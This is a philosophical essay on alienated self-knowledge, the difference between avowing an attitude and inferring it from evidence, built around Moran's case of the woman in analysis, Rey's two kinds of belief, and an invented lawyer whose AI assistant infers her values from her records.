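# Alienated self-knowledge and whether values known only from evidence are one's own

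## What is the difference between avowing an attitude and learning of it from evidence?

Alienated self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mind gained roughly as an observer might gain it. A person correctly concludes from good evidence that she holds a belief, feels an emotion or cares about something, but she cannot express that attitude as her own view of the matter. Philosophers have discussed the condition mostly for beliefs and emotions, often with examples from psychotherapy. It can also arise for values, which matters in practice because software now infers what people value from their records.

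In an invented case, a lawyer lets an AI assistant go through two years of her calendar, messages and spending, and reads in its summary that she values professional standing above her friendships. She cancelled eleven dinners with friends for client events and never cancelled a client event for a friend. She paid for a table at an awards evening in the same week that she told an old friend she couldn't afford the flight to his wedding. She finds this evidence convincing. Yet when she asks herself whether standing is worth more than friends, she answers no, without wavering or embarrassment.

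The question is whether that value is hers. In one sense it is, since the pattern runs through her life and nobody else's. But people also call a view theirs when they would defend it, and in that sense she disowned this one before she finished reading. An evidence-only value is one that evidence convinces a person she has, but that she cannot avow. This example assumes that the assistant's summary is accurate, because she could reject it if it were wrong.

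The case is close to existing research. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a web application that takes the chat histories people export from services such as WhatsApp and Slack and uses a language model to rate each conversation for ten basic values, including achievement and benevolence. The user gets a separate profile for each relationship. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns several days of computer activity into plain observations, groups them and infers a motive behind each group, then repeats the step on its own results. In one example, the system infers that a user named Amy prefers the writing tool Overleaf because using it reinforces her identity as a "serious" academic. Amy could accept that about herself and still think that looking serious is a poor reason to choose a program. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*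 (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes language models trained on a person's own data as an aid to self-knowledge, since such models could make that person's shifting values explicit.

The philosopher Richard Moran supplied most of the vocabulary for the lawyer's trouble in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). The book treats a person who knows her own mind as an agent who makes up her mind, rather than as an observer with an unusually good view of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) counts Moran among the agentialists, who trace the special character of self-knowledge to people's responsibility for their attitudes. Rival theorists trace it to inner observation, self-interpretation or rationality alone.

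### Two questions about one's own mind

An attitude is a state of mind about something, such as the belief that the pharmacy is shut, envy of a colleague, or the importance a person gives to her work. A headache isn't an attitude, because it isn't about anything. To attribute an attitude to someone, including oneself, is to judge from evidence that the person has it.

The evidence can come from someone else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. He is mistaken, so Kate now has a false belief about her own attitude. The evidence can also be private. Lawlor, who thinks that people know their desires by interpreting themselves, describes a woman named Katherine who catches the words "have another" running through her head beside her son's crib. The words could express a longing or just a daydream.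 Katherine imagines a newborn in her arms, notices that the thought makes her happy, and infers that she wants another child. Nobody else could have gathered that evidence, but her conclusion is still an attribution, like Kate's, because she inferred it. Whether a belief about one's own attitude is an attribution therefore doesn't depend on whether the evidence is outer behaviour or inner experience.

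Learning of an attitude from evidence and avowing it answer different questions about oneself. Suppose a colleague has taken credit for the lawyer's work. She might ask, "What do I feel about him?" and notice that she has been taking the stairs to avoid him in the lift, and that his name in her inbox spoils her morning. She concludes that she resents him. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, calls this question theoretical, because a person answers it by discovering a state of mind that was already there. Or she might ask, "What am I to think of him?" To answer that, she considers what he did, whether he knew whose work it was, and whether he has tried to put it right, rather than her own behaviour. This question is deliberative, and she settles it by making up her mind.

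Someone who says "I don't know what I want" may be trying to detect a buried wish or making up their mind about what to order from a menu. Making up one's mind about what to believe means basing one's view on reasons. Moya (2006) points out in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility* that Moran explicitly rejects the idea that people can adopt beliefs at will. The lawyer can't decide that her colleague is innocent just because it would make Monday easier.

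People usually don't notice that the theoretical and deliberative questions are separate, because the answers agree. The lawyer notices because the assistant's summary gives her one answer to the theoretical question about her friends and her standing, and she reaches the opposite answer to the deliberative question when she reflects.

### Avowal and the transparency condition

Someone asks the lawyer whether she thinks the pharmacy is still open. She looks at the time, remembers that it shuts at eight, and says yes. She has answered a question about her own belief by thinking about the pharmacy, not about herself.

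Moran's transparency condition is the requirement that one answer "Do I believe P?" in this way, by considering whether P is true. An avowal is a statement of one's attitude that meets the condition. He took the underlying observation from earlier philosophers, notably Gareth Evans, whose example was a question about a third world war. For attitudes other than belief the outward question changes. To avow resentment, the lawyer would have to consider whether her colleague did anything to resent; to avow a desire, whether the thing is worth wanting. (Other writers use "avowal" more loosely. The expressivists, who compare statements about one's own mind with winces and groans, count "I'm in pain" as an avowal too.)

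Whether the pharmacy is open and whether the lawyer believes it is open are different questions. If the pharmacy closed early for a holiday, she believes it is open when it is not. Some people therefore find the procedure suspect, since she seems to answer a question about her belief by studying the pharmacy. Moran replies that a person who can make up her mind about P has authority over what she believes about P, so the lawyer's conclusion about the pharmacy also settles the question about her belief.

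He does not think that logic guarantees any of this. A man can be afraid of a spider in his bath while admitting that it is harmless. If transparency were a law of logic, such a man could not exist. Still, the man can't regard whether there is anything to fear as irrelevant to whether he is afraid, because fear is fear *of* something, and by his own lights his fear is unwarranted. Transparency is in this sense a norm that people sometimes fail to meet, and the failure counts as something wrong.

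Moran's argument for the norm starts from what it is to deliberate. Suppose the lawyer weighed the evidence about the pharmacy, concluded that it was open, and then had to wait and see whether she would come to believe it. It would be hard to say what the weighing had been for. So anyone who reasons has to assume that her reasons shape her attitudes. Moran thinks she has a right to assume this, because rational thought would be impossible otherwise. This right is general, and particular attitudes may still not respond to her reasons. The spider man has such an attitude, and the lawyer seems to have one too.

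Someone who avows an attitude, unlike someone who merely attributes it to herself, also endorses it. She thinks its object warrants the attitude.

Moya doubts that this amounts to a full theory of self-knowledge, because concluding that the pharmacy is open is different from knowing that one believes it. Moran agrees, and says that people normally reach a conclusion without reflecting on having reached it. But then something else must explain how they know what they believe, and Moya argues that explaining it with Moran's resources leads to a circle or a regress. He also objects that the account fits beliefs people reach by deliberating but fits others badly. Nobody weighs reasons before saying what she believes her own name is. Moran can answer this second objection fairly well, since he requires only that there be room for the deliberative question, whether or not the person ever deliberated.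 The first objection looks harder to meet. It doesn't help the lawyer, though, because it concerns how an avowal could give her knowledge, and she can't make the avowal in the first place.

Shah and Velleman object that someone who answers "Do you believe P?" by thinking about P may form a new belief on the spot and learn nothing about the one she held before. The lawyer's "no" could likewise be a new judgement that reveals little about what moved her for two years. This seems right as far as it goes, and it would explain how the evidence and her answer could both be sound, since she may simply have changed her mind. But then her conduct ought to start changing too. If next year's calendar looks like the last two, the old value is still guiding her conduct, and she still can't avow it.

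### Immediacy without infallibility

A person who avows a belief consults no evidence about herself. Philosophers call this feature immediacy. Moran argues that immediate knowledge can still be mistaken, because calling it immediate only specifies what it does not rest on and leaves open how reliable it is. He borrows a comparison from Wittgenstein. If you shut your eyes and judge what time it is, you don't need to look at a clock or infer the answer from anything, but you may be an hour off.

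There is plenty of evidence that people can be wrong about themselves. In a study by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people explained their preference for one product by its quality, although the products were all alike and position had apparently driven the choice. Wilson later limited the conclusion to the unconscious sources of a decision, saying that such results don't affect people's access to what they currently think. On this view, the lawyer could be badly wrong about why she cancelled the dinners and still be the person to ask about what she thinks friends are worth.

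That special standing is her first-person authority, and if it doesn't come from greater accuracy, it must have another source. Moran suggests, in a line that Moya quotes, that a person may not always know best what he thinks about something, but "it is his business what he thinks about something". An assistant with two years of records may well know more about the lawyer than she does, but that doesn't mean it can make up her mind for her.

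Doyle's *Listening to algorithms* (2024) starts from the feeling that handing inquiry into one's own mind to AI is somehow out of place, and compares it with the use of algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, a person feels entitled to be treated as an exception to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence. The feeling alone proves little, since a guilty defendant may have it too, but Doyle argues that agentialism can justify it.

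### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "I believe it is raining, but it is not." The sentence doesn't contradict itself, and since everyone has some false beliefs, a sentence of this form is true of each of us. The lawyer's colleague can say it of her without absurdity ("She believes it's raining, but it isn't"), and the lawyer can say it of what she believed yesterday. It is absurd only in the first person and the present tense. *Moore's Paradox in Speech*, a survey, presents the puzzle as how it can be absurd to assert something about yourself that might be true. The survey also covers "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", in which the speaker lacks a true belief instead of holding a false one.

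Moran argues that Moore's sentence separates two things that an avowal ordinarily does together. "I believe it is raining" normally ascribes a belief to the speaker and also commits her to the claim that it is raining. In Moore's sentence, she still ascribes the belief to herself but doesn't endorse it. She treats it as she might treat a stranger's belief, as a fact about somebody that leaves open whether it is raining. Moran finds it inadequate to explain the problem by the act of speaking, on the grounds that the speaker takes back with one half of the sentence what she offers with the other, because someone who looked out of the window and silently thought the same thing would have the same problem.

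Moran holds that attributing a belief to oneself and avowing it are two routes to the same state, so "believe" has the same meaning in both cases. This is why a person can be in conflict with herself when only one is available to her. If the word named a different state in each case, there need be no conflict.

The lawyer could say something similar about her values: "I value my standing more than my friends, but it isn't worth more than they are." The evidence might lead her to say this sincerely. It sounds less absurd than the sentence about rain, and people do say such things. Perhaps this kind of split makes more sense for values than for beliefs. Or perhaps "value" in the first half means only that something drives her, in which case the right answer depends on what makes a desire a value. Moran's own central example is an emotion that contains a belief. A woman in psychoanalysis accepts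 that she feels betrayed, but cannot say that anyone betrayed her.

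## What happens in Moran's case of the woman in analysis?

Moran says very little about the woman. She appears in *Discovery and Resolution*, the third chapter of his book, as the sort of patient any therapist would recognise. He gives two versions of the case, in which she is either angry at a dead parent for abandoning her or feels that another child betrayed her or deprived her of something. He doesn't say what the child did. A few pages later he refers to the other person only as "him", and in the next chapter he calls her attitude resentment.

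The changes of wording matter less than they might seem to, because anger at a parent for leaving, a sense of betrayal and resentment all contain an accusation. Whether that accusation is true is a question about the other person. Irritation at a stuck drawer contains no accusation, so Moran couldn't have built his case on it.

### Reporting an attitude without expressing it

Some invented detail makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose the other child was her brother, who at seven told their parents a secret she had made him promise to keep. Now forty, she forgets his birthday every year and nobody else's, dreams that he has locked her out of a house, and goes quiet in sessions when his name comes up. Moran allows the evidence to include dreams, passing thoughts and associations that only she could supply.

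Her analyst puts these things together and suggests that she feels betrayed by her brother. Moran says she relies on her own appreciation of the evidence as well as on the analyst's interpretations, and may become thoroughly convinced. She now has a true and well-grounded belief about herself.

Then she thinks about her brother. He was seven and frightened, and he told the truth when their mother asked him directly. She thinks he didn't betray her. Under the transparency condition, she should be able to tell from this whether she believes he betrayed her, but the answer contradicts what she has just learned about herself.

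Moran says the woman can report the belief but does not express it. She will say "I believe he betrayed me" as a statement about her psychology, much as she might pass on a test result, but she won't say "He betrayed me."

Moran also allows for a milder version, in which she can't settle whether her brother betrayed her. She then has one view of him that she can't avow and is otherwise undecided, whereas if she answers no, she has two views of him that can't both be true. Moran argues mostly from the version in which she answers no, probably because the conflict is plainest there.

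Her position is the one Moore's sentence describes. *Moran, Authority and Estrangement* (2003), MIT OpenCourseWare's seminar notes on the book, treats her as someone who could actually assert "I believe I have been betrayed, but I have not been betrayed." This seems right. "I believe it's raining, but it isn't" sounds mad because people normally have no reason to say the first half except that it is raining. The woman has another reason, which is the evidence of the birthdays and the dreams.

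The lecturer also asks which avowal she is missing. She can't avow the belief that he betrayed her. She can say "I believe that I feel betrayed" transparently, by considering whether she feels betrayed and seeing from the evidence that she does. But believing that he betrayed her may not be the same as feeling betrayed, and Moran moves freely between the two. If the feeling can exist without the belief, she is more like the man who fears a spider he knows to be harmless. Her feeling conflicts with her judgement, but she doesn't hold two contradictory beliefs.

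The forgotten birthdays and the dreams in Moran's sketch would fit an old hurt about as well as they fit a belief. It would be better evidence of a belief if she reasoned from the accusation, for instance by never telling her brother anything in confidence and warning her daughter not to either. The lecturer suggests that a person might reason from a belief in this way even though they can't avow it. If she does, it is hard to deny that she believes her brother betrayed her.

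In the next chapter, Moran widens "express" to cover any behaviour that shows a state of mind, deliberate or not, so a report is one kind of expression. In this sense, the woman expresses her sense of betrayal whenever she forgets the birthday, and again when she tells her analyst what she has learned. She still can't avow it, and Moran introduces avowal as a separate category because neither "report" nor "express" describes what she lacks.

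### Two kinds of belief, like two kinds of jade

The philosopher Georges Rey had already drawn a similar contrast in *Toward a Computational Account of Akrasia and Self-Deception* (1988). (Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement.) As Moran presents it, Rey imagines an "educated neurotic", a man who knows enough psychological theory, and has enough experience of his own case, to say confidently and correctly that he has a repressed resentment, but who can't avow it.

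The man in this example is resentful and believes that he is resentful, so he is divided without being mistaken about his own mind. Something is still wrong with his access to the resentment, and further true beliefs about it wouldn't fix that. In *Intentionality Without Consciousness*, Rey defends the more general claim that a mental state doesn't become conscious merely because the person has another state about it.

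Rey thinks the educated neurotic is still deceiving himself. Moran sees why someone might object to calling this deception, since deception seems to require a falsehood and the man's belief about himself is accurate. Moran still thinks it would make sense to say that the resentment remains repressed.

Rey's explanation is that people have two kinds of attitude. A person's "central" attitudes drive her behaviour, and anyone, including the person herself, can discover them by asking what would explain what she does. Her avowed attitudes are the ones she explicitly endorses. He compares this with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. People could say that there are two kinds of jade without calling either a fake. On this view, the woman has a central belief that her brother betrayed her and an avowed belief that he didn't.

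Other theories of self-deception also pair an unconscious belief with a second state of a different kind. According to *Against The Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, some theorists think this second state is only a disposition to affirm something verbally, while others call it acceptance.

Moran objects that Rey's account removes the conflict it was supposed to explain. If avowed and central beliefs are simply different things, there may be nothing wrong with either. The woman would find one by looking inward and the other by looking outward, and would have no reason to be troubled. Moran adds that avowing a belief is something a person does, so it is part of the evidence about what she centrally believes. He concludes that the two can't be completely distinct types.

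Moran keeps to his view that attribution and avowal are two routes to one state. He borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to show how evidence can call an avowal into question even though the avowal doesn't rest on evidence. A man announces that he is going to bed at midnight, declaring an intention without consulting his record. If a friend points out that he never keeps such resolutions, he can't reply, "True, I never do, but I'm going to bed at midnight," because the friend is doubting the very thing he announced. Similarly, the woman needs no evidence about herself to say that her brother didn't betray her, but such evidence still bears on whether that is all she believes.

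This is a good account of avowal, but the objection to Rey is weaker than it looks. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecturer asks why two kinds of belief couldn't clash, and it's hard to find a reason. A road atlas and a satnav are different kinds of thing, but they clash when one shows a bridge where the other shows open water, because both are meant to represent the same stretch of river. Central and avowed beliefs could clash in the same way if both represent what the brother did. Jade is perhaps a poor comparison, because stones don't represent anything. The lecturer also doubts that Rey has to make the word "belief" ambiguous. The word "human" isn't ambiguous, even though there are two importantly different kinds of human, male and female.

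Moran's point about evidence doesn't help him much either. An avowal could be evidence of a central belief without being one itself, just as smoke is evidence of fire without being fire.

The objection does limit what Rey can say. Her "no" has to be a real judgement about her brother. If it were only a habit of saying certain words, it wouldn't contradict her buried belief, and Moran would be right that the conflict had disappeared. Rey seems able to accept this limit. In *Meta-atheism*, which applies the distinction to religious belief, Rey (2009) is inclined not to count what self-deceived people avow as genuine belief, but he adds that the label doesn't matter. He cares about the psychological structure, and he expects the right theory to allow for many sorts of belief.

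After that concession, Rey and Moran can agree on most of what is going on in the woman, but they still differ about whether she believes that her brother betrayed her. Rey can simply say that she believes it centrally but not avowedly. Moran allows only one kind of belief, so he has to explain how her sincere "no" affects the claim that she believes it.

### Why her denial doesn't cancel the attribution

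Someone might argue that the woman's answer refutes the analyst. She asked herself whether her brother had betrayed her, which is how people ordinarily find out whether they believe such a thing, and concluded that he hadn't. So perhaps she doesn't believe that he betrayed her.

Moran deals with this in two sentences, in the chapter's ninth footnote. He says we would need a reason to give up the attribution, one that gave decisive weight to her avowal, which is "but one piece of evidence", over everything else that has come to light in therapy and outside it.

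This footnote is important because alienated self-knowledge would be impossible if her "no" settled whether she had the attitude. Nobody could then have an attitude they sincerely disavowed. Moran can avoid this conclusion because he treats transparency as a norm rather than a law of logic.

Her avowal still counts for something despite the footnote, since on Moran's view people may normally take the conclusions they reach to be what they believe. But in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran (2004) allows that on a fraught subject a person may reach a conclusion and suspect that it isn't her genuine or abiding belief. Her deliberation may then be a well-meaning story that she tells herself. Neither the avowal nor the other evidence automatically settles what she believes, so a lot depends on how good the other evidence is.

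Moran could have said more about the analyst, who elicits much of the evidence and also interprets it. If the interpretation rested only on one dream about a locked house, the woman's denial should prevail, and the analyst would have made the same mistake as Kate's therapist, who convinced Kate of a distrust she didn't have. It would be worse if the analyst took every denial as confirmation. e-flux's *Not Mother* discusses Freud's account of negation. In its best-known example, a patient insists that a figure in his dream is not his mother, and Freud concludes that it is. An analyst who always reasoned like this could never learn from a denial that an interpretation was wrong. Moran is more careful in his footnote. He treats the woman's denial as evidence against the attribution and says only that other evidence may outweigh it.

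Such weighing can also settle only what the woman believes. To answer that question, she and the analyst can both consider her "no" alongside the birthdays and the dreams. But if she asks what her brother did, her "no" is her judgment of him. She reached it by thinking about his age and his fright, and her dreams are not evidence about either.

Moran therefore holds that she really has the attitude. He says the same of the educated neurotic, whom he describes as having a first-order attitude of resentment and correctly believing that he has it. He also imagines someone telling the woman that her sense of betrayal is groundless. She agrees, but asks how that is relevant to the psychological question, since surely she does feel betrayed. Moran thinks a great deal is wrong with this reply, but he doesn't think she is mistaken about what she feels.

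So whether she has the attitude and whether she can speak for it are separate questions. This holds even though Moran writes that a person is committed to being able to endorse as true the beliefs she calls her own, and says in the 2004 replies that awareness by attribution can come without the ordinary sense that an attitude is "one's own". Both remarks describe how a person stands towards an attitude she has, so neither gives her grounds for denying that she has it.

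A person can also speak for an attitude that has little effect on what she does. Rey quotes John Stuart Mill on Christians who sincerely say that the poor are blessed and that they should give away what they own, but who live by the customs of their nation or class. Mill grants that they believe these doctrines in a way, but he thinks the doctrines have no power in their minds. Like the woman, the lawyer can't speak for the value that her calendar reveals. She also resembles Mill's Christians, because she has made it to few dinners despite the value she can speak for.

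One needn't accept Freud's theory of repression to think that such cases occur. Rey mentions people who knock on wood after boasting, or who worry about their next flight because they have flown so many times without an accident. Many of them would seriously disavow the belief behind the worry but still go on worrying. Rey calls these beliefs "ossified", meaning that they are thin, isolated and rigid, and that reflection doesn't remove them. He also includes the neurotic beliefs that Freudians ascribe to people, if the Freudians are right about them.

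In *Meta-atheism*, Rey says that a religious belief of this ossified kind becomes self-deceptive when a person wholly endorses it instead of just noting it, as she might note a superstition. If the same test applies to the woman, she isn't deceiving herself about her brother, since she notes her belief and rejects it. That would give some support to those in the earlier disagreement who resist calling the educated neurotic self-deceived.

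### Accepting an interpretation and working it through

Psychoanalysts don't begin by assuming that what patients say about their own attitudes is true. But according to Moran, every analyst distinguishes between a patient who accepts an interpretation merely intellectually and one who works it through. Analysts normally regard merely intellectual acceptance as a form of resistance. A patient who works an interpretation through gradually comes to an acknowledgement that makes a felt difference to the rest of her mental life. Moran therefore rejects the inference that a successful patient would end up doing without avowal and would interpret herself as expertly as her analyst does.

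Moran refers his readers to Freud's *Remembering, Repeating and Working-Through* (1914), where the term "working-through" first appears. Freud begins by reminding students how far his technique had moved since its first phase, when he and Josef Breuer tried to bring into focus the moment when a symptom formed. For a while he had hoped that a correct interpretation would be enough, but he found that repression and symptoms could persist even after the patient had accepted one, as e-flux's essay recounts. No Subject's *Working Through* quotes his warning that naming a resistance doesn't end it immediately. The patient needs time. Freud's example was an analysis that seemed stuck but was going as it should.

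The idea of resistance is too convenient for the analyst, who can apply it whether the woman rejects the interpretation or accepts it calmly. Used this way, it would show only that the analyst isn't satisfied. Moran's "felt difference" offers a better test, because its absence should show in things other than the analyst's opinion. For example, the woman accepts the interpretation in March but forgets the birthday again in June. Moran doesn't try to show that psychoanalysis works. His argument requires only a difference between agreeing that one has an attitude and being able to speak for it.

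Moran returned to the subject in 2004 with what he called the Hollywood version of a cure. A man suffers a trauma in childhood and grows up with fears he can't explain. One day he is knocked on the head, remembers everything, puts the fear into words and is free of it. Moran regards this as a fantasy about what repression is and about the power of self-consciousness. People are often fully aware that a drink or a piece of flattery is a temptation they should resist, but this awareness doesn't help them resist it. He sees no reason why becoming aware of a buried fear should help any more.

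In the same reply he says that a person can have full attributional awareness of an attitude that is still fully repressed. This is odd if repression means keeping something from oneself, because the woman could lecture on her sense of betrayal. So lifting the repression must involve more than informing her of the attitude. On Moran's account, she must become able to avow it. He agrees with the psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear that this isn't enough for a cure. One of Lear's patients could avow betrayal all too easily and used it as a defence.

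The treatment could succeed whether or not the woman concludes that her brother betrayed her. As Moran describes it, she lacks the capacity to endorse the attitude, or withhold her endorsement, in a way that affects what she feels. She might go back over the episode and decide that he did betray her, and then she could say so. Or she might decide again that he didn't, and this time the sense of betrayal would weaken because of her decision.

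Moran insists that she won't reach either point by making more and better attributions to herself. A fifth dream about the locked house would make her surer that she feels betrayed, but it wouldn't help her decide whether a frightened seven-year-old had betrayed her.

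## Why should it matter how a person knows her attitude, if she is right about it?

Suppose the woman in analysis could tell at a glance, and without error, everything she believes and feels. She would know of her sense of betrayal without piecing it together from birthdays and dreams. Moran thinks her self-knowledge would still have the same defect, even though she would no longer be gathering it slowly and partly from someone else, which is what seemed odd about it.

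He builds the argument across the third and fourth chapters of *Authority and Estrangement*. In order, it runs:

1. Imagine a person who knows all her attitudes immediately, completely and without error, but only as facts about herself.
2. She still can't speak for an attitude she finds in this way, because she can find it without judging whether its object warrants it.
3. Ordinary first-person authority therefore includes something besides access to the facts, namely the standing to make up one's mind.
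4. If a person can't learn of an attitude by thinking about its object, then her view of that object probably isn't what keeps the attitude going.
5. Such an attitude is isolated from the reasons that would normally sustain or remove it, and to that extent it is irrational.
6. More knowledge of the observer's kind improves her access and nothing else, so no amount of it turns into an avowal.

So how she knows her attitude matters even if she is never wrong about it. Moran is persuasive about the perfect observer and about why adding more attributions doesn't help. His claim that the attitude is isolated from reasons is much easier to dispute.

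### A perfect observer of one's own mind

Moran calls the imagined condition an "ideal symptomatic stance" because the person reads her attitudes as a doctor reads symptoms. He grants her everything a believer in inner observation could ask for. She can read her private thoughts as well as her behaviour, she learns her attitudes as readily as she sees that it's raining, and nobody else is in a position to correct her. He even supposes that she needs no interpretation or inference. She then has "a kind of mind-reading as applied to oneself".

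Suppose a person reads her own mind and finds the belief that the ice on a pond will bear her weight. A telepath who read the same belief in her would know as much about her as she does, but he would still want to look at the ice before stepping on it. She would too, if the reading was all she had. Someone who believes in the ordinary way that the ice will hold has already reached a view about the ice.

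McGeer (2007), in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, accepts Moran's thought experiment and notes that there would be nothing wrong with the telepath, because nobody expects him to control the mind he is reading. People do expect the woman to control her own mind, and being right about her attitudes gives her no power over which ones she forms or loses.

Moran concludes that first-person authority has two parts, which people rarely notice because they normally go together. One is access, a person's ability to say what she believes without consulting evidence. The other is her standing to make up her mind, change it, and endorse or disown what she finds in it. The perfect observer's unlimited access doesn't give her this standing.

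Access comes in degrees and other people can have some of it, whereas standing is all or nothing. Gertler illustrates this in *Agency and self-knowledge* with Nigella, who wants to cook eggplant parmigiana but hates shopping. Nigella tells her brother Nigel that he should make it tonight, because she knows he will then buy the ingredients. She plans to cook it herself because he is terrible at cooking. Nigella has caused Nigel's intention and knows all about it, but she can't avow it. If someone asks Nigel to justify his intention, he has to explain what would be good about his cooking dinner. Nigella thinks nothing would be good about it, so she can only explain what was good about getting him to plan it.

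### Is an attitude she can't avow isolated from reasons?

The woman has known for years that her brother was seven and frightened. If her sense of betrayal depended on what she thinks of him, it should have faded by now, and she should be able to tell whether she still has it by thinking about him, but she can't. Moran takes this to suggest that her view of the facts about her brother has nothing to do with why the feeling persists. He calls such an attitude a kind of fixation.

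Moran thinks people mostly revise their beliefs without attending to them, much as they breathe. He is replying to the philosopher Colin McGinn, who had argued that people need to be aware of their beliefs in order to notice when two of them conflict and give one up. In Moran's example, he knows that he turned off the ringer on his telephone, but when the phone rings, he picks it up and says hello. His belief about the ringer changes without his having to think about it.

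When a person does deliberate, however, awareness of her belief is not enough. Someone who wanted to alter her beliefs from outside would also need to know what they were, as she would need to see the furniture in a room to rearrange it. Moran thinks this is a bad picture of how people change their own minds. A person who discovers that the new job involves even more heavy lifting than the old one stops wanting it, without first inspecting her desire and then trying to change it.

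But if a belief can respond to a ringing telephone even when no one avows it, perhaps the woman's belief can respond to her brother. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer asks whether it can, and whether the repressed beliefs might be the only ones that respond to the facts.

It's easy to fill in such a story. Her brother never learned to keep a secret. Over the years he has passed on things that relatives told him in confidence, some of hers among them, and her coldness has grown after each leak and eased when he behaved well. When her analyst asks about him, she thinks of the frightened seven-year-old and says that he never betrayed her. In this version her unavowed belief has followed the evidence for thirty years, while the view she can speak for has stayed fixed on one afternoon. (Huckleberry Finn, whose sympathies are wiser than the principles he would defend, is the usual example from fiction.)

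Moran can accept some of this, since he grants that a person's deliberation on a painful subject may be a story she tells herself. He first writes that the failure to avow *suggests* isolation, but he soon says outright that a belief a person can't avow is "cognitively isolated" and out of reach of the normal ways of reviewing and revising beliefs. The objection seems to defeat that claim, and with it the claim that an attitude she can't avow must be irrational. Moran can still make the weaker claim that she herself can't bring a reason to bear on the attitude by considering it. If a cousin confesses to one of the leaks, her coldness towards her brother may or may not ease, and she will have to wait and see. This is enough to explain why she can't speak for the coldness, but it gives her no reason to assume that, of her two views of her brother, the disowned one is mistaken.

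People can also avow attitudes that are badly out of touch with the facts. Gertler describes a father, Roy, whose daughter asks him for a loan to open a restaurant. Roy knows that most restaurants close within a year, and he deliberates carefully. But because he loves her, he gives the statistic less weight than he would if a stranger had asked, is more impressed by her cooking than he should be, and hardly thinks about her lack of business experience. He concludes that the restaurant will probably succeed. He can avow this belief by considering what he takes to be the evidence, as the transparency condition requires, but he was already optimistic, and his optimism determined which evidence he relied on.

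So being able to avow a belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for the belief to follow the facts. If avowal matters, it must be for some reason other than guaranteeing a sound belief.

### Why more evidence never adds up to an avowal

Moran uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. As he nears the tables, the gambler examines his resolution to see whether it will hold. It looks weak when he treats it as a fact about his past, because any strength it had came from his reasons for quitting, and he has stopped thinking about those. A friend can sensibly rely on the resolution, because the friend's checking doesn't affect it. But when the gambler looks for evidence that he will keep it, he shows that he is no longer resolved, so there is less evidence to find.

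In a more everyday example, a man can't decide whether to take a job, so he tosses a coin. It comes up heads, which means he should take it. Then he wonders whether he really wants the coin to bind him, and he decides to toss it again to make sure.

The first toss settled something only because he had committed to abide by it, so tossing the coin again is not a cautious check, like repeating a measurement. If he is still committed, he has nothing left to find out. If he isn't, he has presumably thought of a reason against the job, and he would do better to think about that reason than to toss again. He has also just watched himself back out of one toss, which is good evidence that he will back out of the next.

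One might object that the man knew he was free to back out of the first toss too. Moran answers in a footnote that believing one is free to back out differs from having a reason to expect that one will. He also allows that people toss coins to find out what they want. Seeing heads may make the man picture the job vividly and realise that he dreads it. But then he is learning from the job as he pictures it, and he would hardly have pictured it so vividly unless he had half believed that the coin bound him.

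Something similar happens when people treat their own beliefs as evidence. If a reliable neighbour believes that it's raining, that is a reason to take an umbrella. But if I need my own belief that it's raining as a further reason to think so, the original evidence can't have convinced me, and an unconvinced person's belief is weak evidence. O'Brien (2003), in *Moran on Agency and Self-knowledge*, gives a similar example about taste. If someone judges a painting beautiful in its line and colour, and then adds that it must be beautiful because it led her to judge it so, we begin to doubt that she meant her first judgement.

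The woman's case is somewhat different, because her sense of betrayal doesn't depend on her being convinced that her brother betrayed her, so she can treat it as evidence without weakening it. She might reason that she isn't a suspicious person and must have noticed something about him to feel this way. She might then look back over the years, find the later leaks and conclude that he did betray her. Her attributions would have led to an avowal without amounting to one, because the judgement she now avows is about the leaks and based on them. Moran's claim that better attributions will never bring her to avow the belief seems too strong if it means that they can't prompt her to reconsider her brother's conduct, but it is right if it means that they can't substitute for reconsidering it.

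A remark of Wittgenstein's helps to show that certainty isn't what she lacks. He observes that people say "I hope you'll come", but not "I believe I hope you'll come". A guest who heard the second version might not feel entirely welcome. Moran points out that the host wouldn't fix this by adding that she has no doubt she hopes he'll come. Even after telling him everything she knows about her state of mind, she would still sound as if she might disown it.

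### Can an observer's knowledge explain the difference?

Brie Gertler, who invented Roy and Nigella, thinks that treating an attitude as a commitment really does differ from merely noticing that one has it. But in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018), she denies that the difference lies in how people know their attitudes. She defends empiricism about self-knowledge, the view that this knowledge, like other knowledge, rests on evidence or on some reliable process. Agentialists such as Moran and Tyler Burge hold that in central cases self-knowledge rests on an entitlement people have because they are rational agents.

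Burge describes a juror who believes that a defendant is guilty, realises that his evidence is weak, and finds that he still believes it. The juror then has to look for a way to make his reasons change his belief. Burge concludes that self-knowledge gained by observation can't support critical reasoning, because it links a person's assessment of her belief to the belief itself only by brute causation.

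Gertler responds by comparing the juror with a colleague who discovers the same belief in the same observational way. Each pictures the defendant, notices that the man in the picture seems guilty, and infers that this is what he or she believes. Both then review the prosecution's case and see that it is weak. The colleague stops believing the defendant is guilty at once. The original juror still believes it, so he repeatedly imagines the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime, as the defendant claims he was, until he no longer believes it. Although the jurors learned of their beliefs in the same way, those beliefs responded differently when they saw a reason to give them up.

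Gertler compares them with Sebastian Gallegos, a Marine corporal who lost an arm in Afghanistan and had to learn to use a robotic one. To bend its elbow, he had to think about contracting a biceps that was no longer there. Before the injury, he could salute just because he had a reason to, but with the new arm he would first have to work out how. Gertler says that a person occupies the "agential position" on doing something, relative to certain reasons, if she can do it directly on the basis of those reasons. With enough practice, Gallegos could regain that position on saluting. On Gertler's account, to avow an attitude is partly to convey that one occupies the agential position on keeping or revising it.

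The brute connection that worried Burge can then also be rational. If seeing that a belief is unjustified directly causes a person to drop it, she has done what reason requires, even though the mechanism could have failed.

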